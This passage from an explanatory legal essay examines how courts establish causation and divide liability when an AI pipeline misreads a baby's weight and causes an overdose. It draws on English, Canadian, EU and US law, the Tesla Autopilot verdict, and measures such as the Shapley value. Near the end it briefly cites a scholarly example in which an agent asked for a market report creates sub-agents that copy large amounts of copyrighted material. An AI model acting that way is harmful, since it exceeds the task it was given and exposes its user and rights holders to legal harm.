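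*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) applied the same idea to workers who had breathed asbestos dust while working for several careless employers. They developed mesothelioma, and science could not identify whose fibres were responsible. The House of Lords again accepted proof of a materially increased risk. Davison (2026), in *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State*, a High Court judgment, quotes the conditions that Lord Rodger set out in *Fairchild*. The main ones are:

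- Given the current state of science, it is inherently impossible for the claimant to prove exactly how the injury came about.
- The defendant's wrong materially increased the risk to this claimant and could have caused the injury.
- The injury came from that kind of risk, and any other possible source worked in substantially the same way.

The last condition explains *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), in which a premature baby lost his sight. A doctor had given him too much oxygen, but several unrelated medical conditions could also have blinded him, so proof of increased risk was not enough. The overdose claim would have the same problem if an infection could have caused the baby's injuries.

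In 2006, the House of Lords decided that the other source of risk did not have to be wrongful, and that each defendant should pay only for its share of that risk. Parliament quickly restored full liability for mesothelioma.

### The care home claims

*Rehman* concerned 23 claims over care home residents who died of Covid-19 in the first wave of the pandemic. The government had not told homes to isolate for 14 days new arrivals who had no symptoms. The families argued that this policy, along with the homes' own failings, had let in more of the virus. They accepted that they could not show which particles had infected anyone.

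The families first relied on material contribution, the rule from *Bonnington*. They argued that infection depends on the dose, so extra virus in the air had contributed to it. Master Davison assumed that they were right about the dose but rejected the argument. The worker in *Bonnington* had definitely inhaled his employer's dust, and all of it had helped cause his disease. The families could show only more virus in the air, which made infection more likely.

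They also relied on *Fairchild*, but the judge held that "inherently impossible" must describe a whole class of claims, not one claim that lacks evidence. Claimants can sometimes prove where they caught Covid-19. In another case, workers at a chicken-processing factory pointed to a burst of infections there and to how few people some of them had met elsewhere. A High Court judge thought their case arguable.

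One of the defence barristers suggested comparing the care home families with a mesothelioma victim. Even if cameras had filmed the victim's entire working life and scientists had monitored every workplace, the victim still couldn't prove whose fibres caused the disease. Similar records would have helped the care home families a great deal, so their problem was a lack of evidence.

A Master is a fairly junior judge, and CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* noted that the families might appeal. But the judgment applies long-standing decisions of higher courts, and its reasoning applies easily to software. If complete logs would have answered the question, an English court will probably treat a missing log as an ordinary failure of proof. CMS also warns against relying on disclosure to fill the gaps after conceding the central point. The baby's lawyers should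 therefore not concede, before seeing the logs, that nobody can identify the faulty step.

### Canada's version

In *Clements v. Clements* (2012), a man rode an overloaded motorcycle too fast in the rain, with his wife on the back. A nail had punctured the rear tyre, and when it fell out, the tyre deflated and they crashed. Experts could not say whether she would have escaped injury if he had ridden more slowly with a lighter load. The trial judge held him liable for increasing the risk.

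The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed and ordered a new trial under the but-for test. It allowed a claimant to rely on increased risk only if

1. the harm would not have happened but for the carelessness of two or more people, and
2. through no fault of the claimant, it is impossible to show which of them was a but-for cause, because each can blame the others.

The husband was the only careless person, so the exception did not apply. The Court added that the but-for test does not require scientific precision, and that judges can draw common-sense inferences from the evidence.

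The Canadian exception fits the three vendors of mislabelled training data well. Together, their mistakes accounted for eight of every ten misreadings, so the overdose probably would not have happened but for their combined carelessness. No vendor accounted for more than half of the misreadings, and each can blame the other two. An English court might first ask whether engineers could retrain the model without each vendor's examples in turn to see which ones mattered. If that could in principle give an answer, the problem isn't inherently impossible to solve, and *Fairchild* probably doesn't apply.

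### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturers took care. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, and developers of defective software components can also be liable. The Directive covers injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It would cover the baby's overdose, but not Dana's lost interview or the frozen bank account.

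A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts towards a finding of defect, which increases the checking tool vendor's risk of liability. The pharmacist's carelessness does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the baby.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several rules make this easier:

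| What the claimant establishes | What the court then does |
|---|---|
| A plausible claim | Orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", within limits that protect trade secrets |
| The defendant failed to disclose that evidence | Presumes a defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage, or obviously malfunctioned | Presumes a defect |
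| The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with that defect | Presumes the causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Presumes whichever is both likely and too difficult to prove |

Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. A company that withholds its logs faces a presumption of defect, but not automatically one of causation, so the claimant still needs another rule from the table to establish causation.

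The recitals to *Directive 2024/2853* list a claimant's having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of excessive difficulty. They also say that a claimant shouldn't have to meet the usual standard of proof, which "often calls for a high degree of probability". This will help claimants most in countries that normally require near certainty. In Ireland, which already uses the balance of probabilities, a claimant who shows that a causal link is "likely" may have met the usual standard anyway.

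The Directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, which is a serious gap for pipelines. A hospital that only uses the software will often not be a defendant under the Directive, so access to the hospital's trace depends on national law.

### National laws

A directive doesn't create obligations for private companies until a country puts it into national law. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft legislation. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but the government had still not introduced a bill by 4 December.

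The rules may also differ between countries. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or weaker national rules. In Germany, where parties traditionally have little access to each other's documents, DIHK's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025) objected that the draft's disclosure rules contradicted fundamental principles of civil procedure. DIHK, which represents the chambers of commerce, said companies would need elaborate documentation to protect themselves against speculative requests for evidence.

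Ordinary negligence claims, such as one against the hospital for understaffing, fall outside the Directive. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with a presumption of causation for fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over reviving the proposal.

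### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, approved a project on AI liability in October 2024. According to ALI's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project aims to derive principles from existing tort law, but only members and participants can read the drafts.

Mark Geistfeld, the law professor who leads the drafting, said in a May 2026 podcast (Kaplinsky and Geistfeld's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*) that the project had not yet looked at causation in depth, but that he expected it to be among the hardest and most contentious issues. Because AI models are probabilistic, the closest comparisons are with drugs that harm a small percentage of users, chemicals that raise the risk of cancer, and doctors whose delays reduce a patient's chance of survival.

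Geistfeld worries that if nobody can ever prove causation, a developer's duty of care means nothing and victims have "a right without a remedy", which may violate some state constitutions. But Geistfeld also thinks courts shouldn't give claimants a "free pass" just because proof is difficult. For some opaque systems, Geistfeld suspects the answer will be targeted strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. This would remove the need to work out what a carefully tested model would have done, though the claimant would still have to connect the system with the harm.

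The whole project could easily take a decade, although Geistfeld expects courts to cite early drafts.

### If the developer deleted its logs

Suppose the dosing pipeline also contains a converter, a short program from the pipeline vendor that puts numbers into a standard format. The hospital's trace shows that the baby's record entered the pipeline and that 84 kg reached the dosing model. Either the extraction model or the converter dropped the decimal point. Only the extraction model's developer logged that model's output, and the developer has deleted those logs.

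If both firms were careless and the claimant sues both, *Summers* shifts the burden of proof to them, and the Canadian exception probably applies too. The pipeline vendor can probably clear itself by running its converter on "8.4" and showing that it always returns 8.4. The developer has no comparable evidence, so it will probably be liable. If the vendor was careful, *Summers* doesn't apply, but the claimant can run the same test and prove by elimination that the extraction model caused the error. *Sindell* doesn't help because the hospital knows who supplied each part, and *Fairchild* probably doesn't apply because the logs would have shown which part caused the error.

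Courts can also penalise the deletion itself. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act if a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence that it should have kept for a lawsuit, and the lost evidence cannot be replaced. But the judge can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. If the developer automatically deleted its logs after 30 days, before anyone had connected the overdose with its model, it would probably face no penalty.

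English judges focus more on whether the defendant should have made the record. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed in its duty to measure noise on its ships, then argued that the noise had not been excessive. The Court of Appeal said judges in such cases should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the employer's critically. This approach would help the baby if the developer had a duty to keep its logs.

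Under the Directive, deleted logs are arguably no longer "at the defendant's disposal", so failing to produce them may not trigger the presumption of defect. The text allows this reading, though it would be strange for a company to do better by deleting its logs than by hiding them. According to the recitals, a product that lacks a legally required logging function is presumed defective, but that doesn't clearly cover a product that made the logs properly before someone deleted them. The claimant may have to rely on excessive difficulty, which under the Directive can arise "in particular" from technical complexity. That wording leaves room for other reasons, such as missing records.

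### If the model is gone

Now suppose the logs survive and show that the extraction model returned 84 kg, but the developer has retired that version and kept no copy. It is clear which model made the mistake, but a claimant in negligence must also show that proper testing would have prevented it. Without a copy, an expert can't correct the model and re-run it to test this.

The situation resembles *Clements*, where one person was careless and the question was whether more care would have prevented the injury. *Summers* and *Sindell* don't help here because they deal with doubts about who caused the harm. To decide whether more care would have prevented the harm, a judge could still draw inferences from other evidence, such as old test reports, errors on similar records, or the next version's performance if that version is similar enough.

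*McGhee* is the closest precedent for the claimant, because skipping the tests increased the risk, as the lack of showers did in that case. But a court following *Rehman* would probably find that proof was not inherently impossible, because a stored copy of the model would have helped. The model's randomness wouldn't change that, since a court can rely on its error rate.

The Directive leads to a different result because the claimant doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. If the misreading shows that the model was defective, the court presumes that the defect caused the overdose, because an overdose is the kind of damage such a defect typically causes. The developer then has to rebut that presumption without the lost model, which would have been its best evidence, whereas in negligence the loss hurts the claimant.

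If the developer has an archived copy, the court may order it to disclose relevant evidence about the model. The Directive's recitals extend disclosure to documents that a defendant creates by "compiling or classifying the available evidence". The Directive probably doesn't require the developer to run the old model again, because that would produce new evidence.

### Who should bear the doubt?

Suppose a careless developer's model contributes to 100 overdoses and proper testing would have prevented 40, but the evidence can't show which 40. Each claimant has a 40 per cent chance of being right, so under the ordinary rule all of them lose and the developer avoids paying for 40 overdoses it caused. With a presumption of causation that the developer can't rebut, all 100 win and it pays for 60 overdoses it didn't cause. The presumption leads to more wrong outcomes here, as it does whenever the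 chance is below half. When the chance is above half, claimants don't need a presumption under the common-law standard.

This makes the objection to presumptions look very strong because it assumes that the evidence stays the same. If the developer has kept the model and can show which 60 overdoses would have happened anyway, it pays for only the 40 it caused. The best reason for a presumption is therefore that it gives firms a reason to keep their records and produce them, which is also the best reason for the two-stage burden in whistleblower cases.

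*Summers* and *Fairchild* need a different justification. The hunters knew no more than their victim about whose pellet hit him, and no employer could have identified the fatal fibre, so shifting the burden produced no new evidence. The courts thought it fairer for careless people to bear the uncertainty than for an innocent victim to. That is reasonable when every possible culprit was careless, but harder to defend when the other possible cause was innocent.

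Logs from a hospital pipeline contain patients' records, which data protection law discourages companies from storing for longer than they need. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, the EU AI Act generally requires providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months. But under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and can generally sue up to ten years after the product went on the market. A developer that keeps its logs only for the minimum period could easily delete them before the baby's parents find out that a model read the weight.

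## Dividing responsibility among several causes

Under most causal tests, the overdose has several causes, so a court may hold the developer, the tool vendor and the hospital all liable. It must then decide how much each pays, which lawyers call apportionment.

### Who covers an unpaid share

Suppose the baby's losses come to $1 million, and a jury puts 50 per cent of the fault on the hospital (including the pharmacist's part), 30 per cent on the extraction model's developer and 20 per cent on the checking tool's vendor.

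Under joint and several liability, the baby's parents can collect the whole $1 million from the hospital, the developer or the tool vendor, and whichever one pays can then claim contributions from the other two. Under several liability, each pays only its own percentage. The two rules give the same result if everyone can pay. If the tool vendor is bankrupt, the hospital and the developer must cover its $200,000 under the first rule, while the parents lose that money under the second.

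Comparative fault also assigns a percentage of the fault to the claimant. For example, a company that sues over a bad payment may have approved the payment without reading it. Some American states reduce the claimant's damages in proportion to its share of the fault, however large. Most award nothing to a claimant who was mainly at fault.

English courts generally make each wrongdoer liable for the whole of an indivisible injury, then divide the damages among them. American states differ, and Colorado mostly uses several liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share. Under the section of the Colorado Revised Statutes headed *Civil liability cases*, defendants are jointly liable only if they "consciously conspire and deliberately pursue a common plan" to commit a wrong. Three firms whose models happen to misread the same record would not be jointly liable under this test, because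 they have no common plan.

Colorado jurors can also assign fault to someone who isn't in the case, if the claimant has settled with that person or a defendant identifies them in time. A defendant who doesn't know the person's name can give the best identification possible. In the variant where an orchestrator picks its checking tool from an online directory, the hospital could therefore try to blame the tool's unidentified maker. The parents would probably never recover the share of damages that jurors assigned to that maker.

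### When a low threshold is affordable

Under joint and several liability, any party that meets the causal test may have to pay all the damages. A vendor of mislabelled training data with 1 per cent of the fault could owe the parents the full $1 million. Under several liability it would owe $10,000, so it matters much less whether a generous test counts it as a cause. A legislature that wants a "contributing factor" test for pipelines could reasonably combine it with several liability.

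In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but only severally liable for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. This helps explain why Owens-Illinois faced a large judgment in *Rutherford* despite its small share of the fault.

The threshold still matters under several liability. A firm whose carelessness made no difference has to pay something if the test counts it as a cause, as well as paying its lawyers. Each defendant also now benefits when the court finds more causes, because every extra careless party can reduce that defendant's share. If the developer persuades the jurors to put 10 per cent on each of three bankrupt data vendors, the parents lose $300,000. Claimants, rather than defendants, may then argue for a strict test.

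### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

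Angulo and Benavides's family settled with McGee and sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. Reuters (2025) reported compensatory damages of $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million. McGee was not a defendant, so the verdict did not require him to pay the rest. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

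The damages Tesla owed depended heavily on who was suing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that a driver with 67 per cent of the fault would recover nothing in most states. In a pipeline, a user who loses money after approving an agent's payment without reading it is in the driver's position, while the baby is in the bystander's.

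In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the only but-for cause, citing his admission that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. The admission makes his inattention a but-for cause, but it doesn't rule out others. Tesla had a better argument about the baseline. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla said no car on the market in 2019 could have prevented the crash. In its view, the claimants were only speculating that restricting Autopilot to certain roads, or watching the driver with a camera, would have made him look up. If Tesla is right, its design was not a cause, and there is no responsibility to divide. Tesla argued in the alternative that McGee's share should be much closer to 100 per cent.

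In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argued that the verdict would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features. Those states' attorneys general also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

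The division of fault may also limit punitive damages. Tesla says Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages. If the cap is calculated from Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, it is about $128 million, and the court would have to reduce the punitive award. If it is calculated from the full $129 million, it is $387 million and has no effect.

### Fault and causation

The jury must have thought that both the driver's inattention and Tesla's conduct caused the crash. If each was necessary for the crash, both made the same difference, so the 67–33 split presumably reflects how badly the jurors thought the driver and Tesla had behaved.

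In American law, juries consider both fault and causation when dividing responsibility. The Third Restatement's volume on apportionment lists two factors: the nature of each party's risky conduct, including the party's awareness of the risk, and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. English judges similarly consider blameworthiness and what they call "causative potency".

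Fault and causal contribution can vary separately. A pharmacist who sees that a dose is ten times too high and approves it anyway is far more at fault than one who approves it without looking, but either approval has the same effect on the patient. Conversely, two factories may be equally careless even though one discharges 100 kg of pollutant into a river and the other 60 kg.

Jurors rarely have to explain the percentages they assign. The claimants in *Benavides* alleged several design defects as well as inadequate warnings, but the jury gave a single figure for Tesla's share of responsibility. Researchers have tried to measure causal contribution more exactly, and two of their measures are easy to apply to the overdose.

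### Counting the changes that make a step decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each cause a degree of responsibility equal to

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that one would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0.

They illustrate it with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6.

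In the original dosing example, the misreading, the missing flag and the approval each have a degree of 1, because correcting any of them would have saved the baby. In the voting variant, where three models all read 84 kg, correcting one misreading changes the outcome only if another model also reads the weight correctly. Each misreading therefore has a degree of 1/2, while the missing flag and the approval still have a degree of 1.

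There is some evidence that people think this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which people judged the members of a group whose task was to count triangles. It reports that Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted those judgments better than either a simple but-for model or a model based on how far each member's count was from the right answer. However, miscounting triangles is different from neglecting a duty to a patient, so the findings may not apply to such cases.

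The measure isn't suitable for dividing damages. The degrees of responsibility in the original dosing example add up to 3, so a court would have to rescale them. Unused backups also reduce them. When Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0. By the same reasoning, the developer of the main extraction model gets 1/2 if an equally faulty fallback was available. It would be odd to reduce that developer's share because of another firm's faulty model that never ran.

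Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what someone knew or ought to have known beforehand. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by the likelihood of each. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows who it is. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

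The same calculation works for a firm that supplies one of the three voting models. Suppose its model will misread a faint decimal point, and the firm reasonably believes that each of the other two has an independent 1-in-10 chance of misreading it too. Suppose also that the checking tool raises no alert and the pharmacist approves everything.

| What the other two models do | Probability | Firm's degree of responsibility |
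|---|---|---|
| Both read correctly | 0.81 | 0, because there is no overdose |
| One misreads | 0.18 | 1 |
| Both misread | 0.01 | 1/2 |

The firm's degree of blame is 0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.185. If the firm should have known that all three models shared the same flaw, the case in the last row becomes certain and the firm's blame rises to 0.5. That seems right, since a vote gives little protection when all the models make the same mistake.

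Blame in this sense is closer to legal fault, but Chockler and Halpern deliberately ignore intentions and the other options a person had. Negligence depends heavily on those options, especially whether a cheap precaution was available.

### The Shapley value

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain or loss. To apply it here, we imagine a pipeline with no failures and add the actual failures one at a time, in every possible order. A failure's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which the harm first occurs when that failure is added. Each order has exactly one such failure, so the values always add up to 1.

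The three failures in the original example can be ordered in six ways. The harm is complete only after the last failure, and each failure comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3 of the responsibility.

If we divide only the responsibility for the wrong majority, the three misreadings in the vote also get 1/3 each, because the second misreading to arrive completes that majority and each misreading comes second in two of the six possible orders. If we divide responsibility for the whole overdose among all five failures, each misreading gets 1/10, and the missing flag and the approval get 7/20 each. The extraction stage's total share is then 30 per cent, slightly less than when the hospital used a single model.

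An expert could use replays to find out which combinations of failures are enough to cause harm. Three failures have eight combinations, but twelve have 4,096, which is one practical reason to keep the list of failures short.

### Splitting the checking tool

Like other tests of size, the Shapley value depends on how an engineer divided the work. Suppose the checking tool makes ten checks, any one of which would raise a flag if it worked. All ten must fail for the tool to raise no flag, so the overdose now requires twelve failures instead of three, and each comes last in one-twelfth of the orders. The misreading's share falls from 1/3 to 1/12, although the extraction model did the same thing.

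Splitting a tool into several calls can also reduce the firm's share of responsibility. In the earlier version of the ten-call tool, any two failed calls are enough to keep it silent. The second failed call usually comes early in the order, before the misreading or the approval, so the calls seldom complete the harm.

| Design of the checking tool | Misreading | Checking tool in total | Approval |
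|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Ten checks, all of which must fail | 8.3% | 83.3% | 8.3% |
| Ten checks, any two of which must fail | 47.7% | 4.5% | 47.7% |

The vendor's mistake was the same in all three designs. A court that used these figures would charge the vendor anything from $45,000 to $833,000 of the $1 million. (Chockler and Halpern's measure also varies. Each failed check has a degree of 1 in the second design and 1/9 in the third.)

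Grouping the failures by responsible party before dividing responsibility solves this problem. The vendor's ten checks then count as one failure, and the vendor, the developer and the hospital each get a third of the responsibility, whichever design the vendor chose. In 1977 the mathematician Guillermo Owen worked out a version of the Shapley value that divides the total among groups and then among the members of each group. A court needs only the division among groups, because each group here is a party that may owe damages.

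However, grouping failures by party means that a party's second failure adds nothing to its causal share. Suppose the hospital wrote the outdated table itself and is also responsible for the pharmacist's approval. Counting failures would give the hospital 2/3 and the developer 1/3, whereas counting parties gives each of them 1/2. The jurors therefore have to take the hospital's second failure into account when they assess fault. The Colorado Revised Statutes make this easier by allowing a claimant to pursue an employer for its own negligence even after the employer has accepted liability for an employee's. The jurors could then hear about the hospital's staffing and its table as well as the pharmacist's approval.

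Grouping by party doesn't help if ten unrelated firms supply the ten checks. The developer's share is 8.3 per cent if all ten checks have to fail for the harm to occur and 47.7 per cent if two failures are enough. Treating the ten firms as one group would remove the difference, but someone would have to justify that choice, perhaps by pointing out that the firms all sold parts for the same tool.

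### Does causation come in degrees?

These measures assume that one cause can contribute more than another, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *Degrees of Causation* that it does. They start from the NESS test and compare how often each event is a necessary element of a sufficient set. In the original example there is only one sufficient set, so the three failures contribute equally. If the tool makes ten checks that all have to fail, there are twelve equal contributions, so this measure also depends on the layout.

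Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that wrongdoers should pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. Under his proposal, if the pharmacist had taken proper care and still missed the error, the developer could attribute part of the harm to that innocent mistake and leave the parents to bear that part. Under the present rules, the developer would usually pay for the whole injury, as the hospital did in *Bailey*.

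Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, denies that causation comes in degrees. The original dosing example supports this view. The baby was harmed because all three failures happened together, and asking which contributed most is like asking whether length or width contributes more to a rectangle's area. Any answer, including "a third each", comes from a rule for dividing contributions, not from what happened that night.

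The objection is weaker when contributions can be measured in the same unit and added together. Examples include a billing agent's overcharges and pollution from two factories that does damage in proportion to its weight. Courts can divide such losses by causation before they consider fault.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, offer a method for cases between these extremes, where one wrong follows another and makes the loss worse. Suppose the overdose does $100,000 of damage, and the hospital then carelessly delays treatment, which adds $300,000. Leaving aside the tool and the pharmacist, the developer alone is responsible for the first $100,000. Both wrongs were necessary for the additional $300,000, so the Shapley value splits it equally. The developer pays $250,000 in total and the hospital pays $150,000. If the judge thinks the hospital's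 delay was twice as bad as the developer's carelessness, a weighted version divides the $300,000 two to one, so each pays $200,000 in total.

This is a sensible use of the Shapley value because it doesn't assume that causation comes in degrees. Causation determines which parts of the loss each party has to help pay for, and fault determines how they share each part. The loss from a single overdose with three necessary causes has only one part, so the percentages should depend on fault.

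### The system's behaviour as evidence of fault

Jurors who have to compare a model developer with a hospital need evidence about how carefully each behaved, and much of it may come from the AI system itself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a framework for using that evidence without treating the system as a legal person. A court would examine three features of the system, each of which stands in for something that the law normally looks for in people:

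- **Goal-directedness**, meaning how the system pursues its goals, stands in for intent.
- **Predictive processing**, meaning how it anticipates results, stands in for foresight.
- **Safety architecture**, meaning its safeguards, stands in for the standard of care.

The court would then place these features on a causal graph of the people, firms and AI systems involved, and use it to divide culpability among developers, fine-tuners (firms that adapt a model with further training), deployers and users. In one of Mukherjee and Chang's examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Because the user's request was lawful and general, the court would look at how the system came to behave this way and whose choices made it possible.

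For a negligence claim such as the overdose, safety architecture is the most useful of the three. Jurors could ask whether the extraction model returned an error when a decimal point was unclear, whether the pipeline compared new weights with old ones, and whether the screen showed the baby's age. Each question concerns a decision by an identifiable firm. Goal-directedness matters less because negligence doesn't require intent, and a highly goal-directed system may have a careful developer and a reckless user.

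Working out who gave the system a particular feature is harder. A model may guess at faint decimal points because its developer trained it to always give an answer, because a fine-tuner rewarded speed, or because the hospital's instructions told it never to leave a field blank. A graph that records only the model's behaviour can't separate these explanations. An expert could remove the fine-tuning, then the hospital's instructions, and see when the model stops guessing. If it stops only after the instructions are removed, the jurors have a good reason to put more of the fault on the hospital, unless the developer had recommended those instructions.
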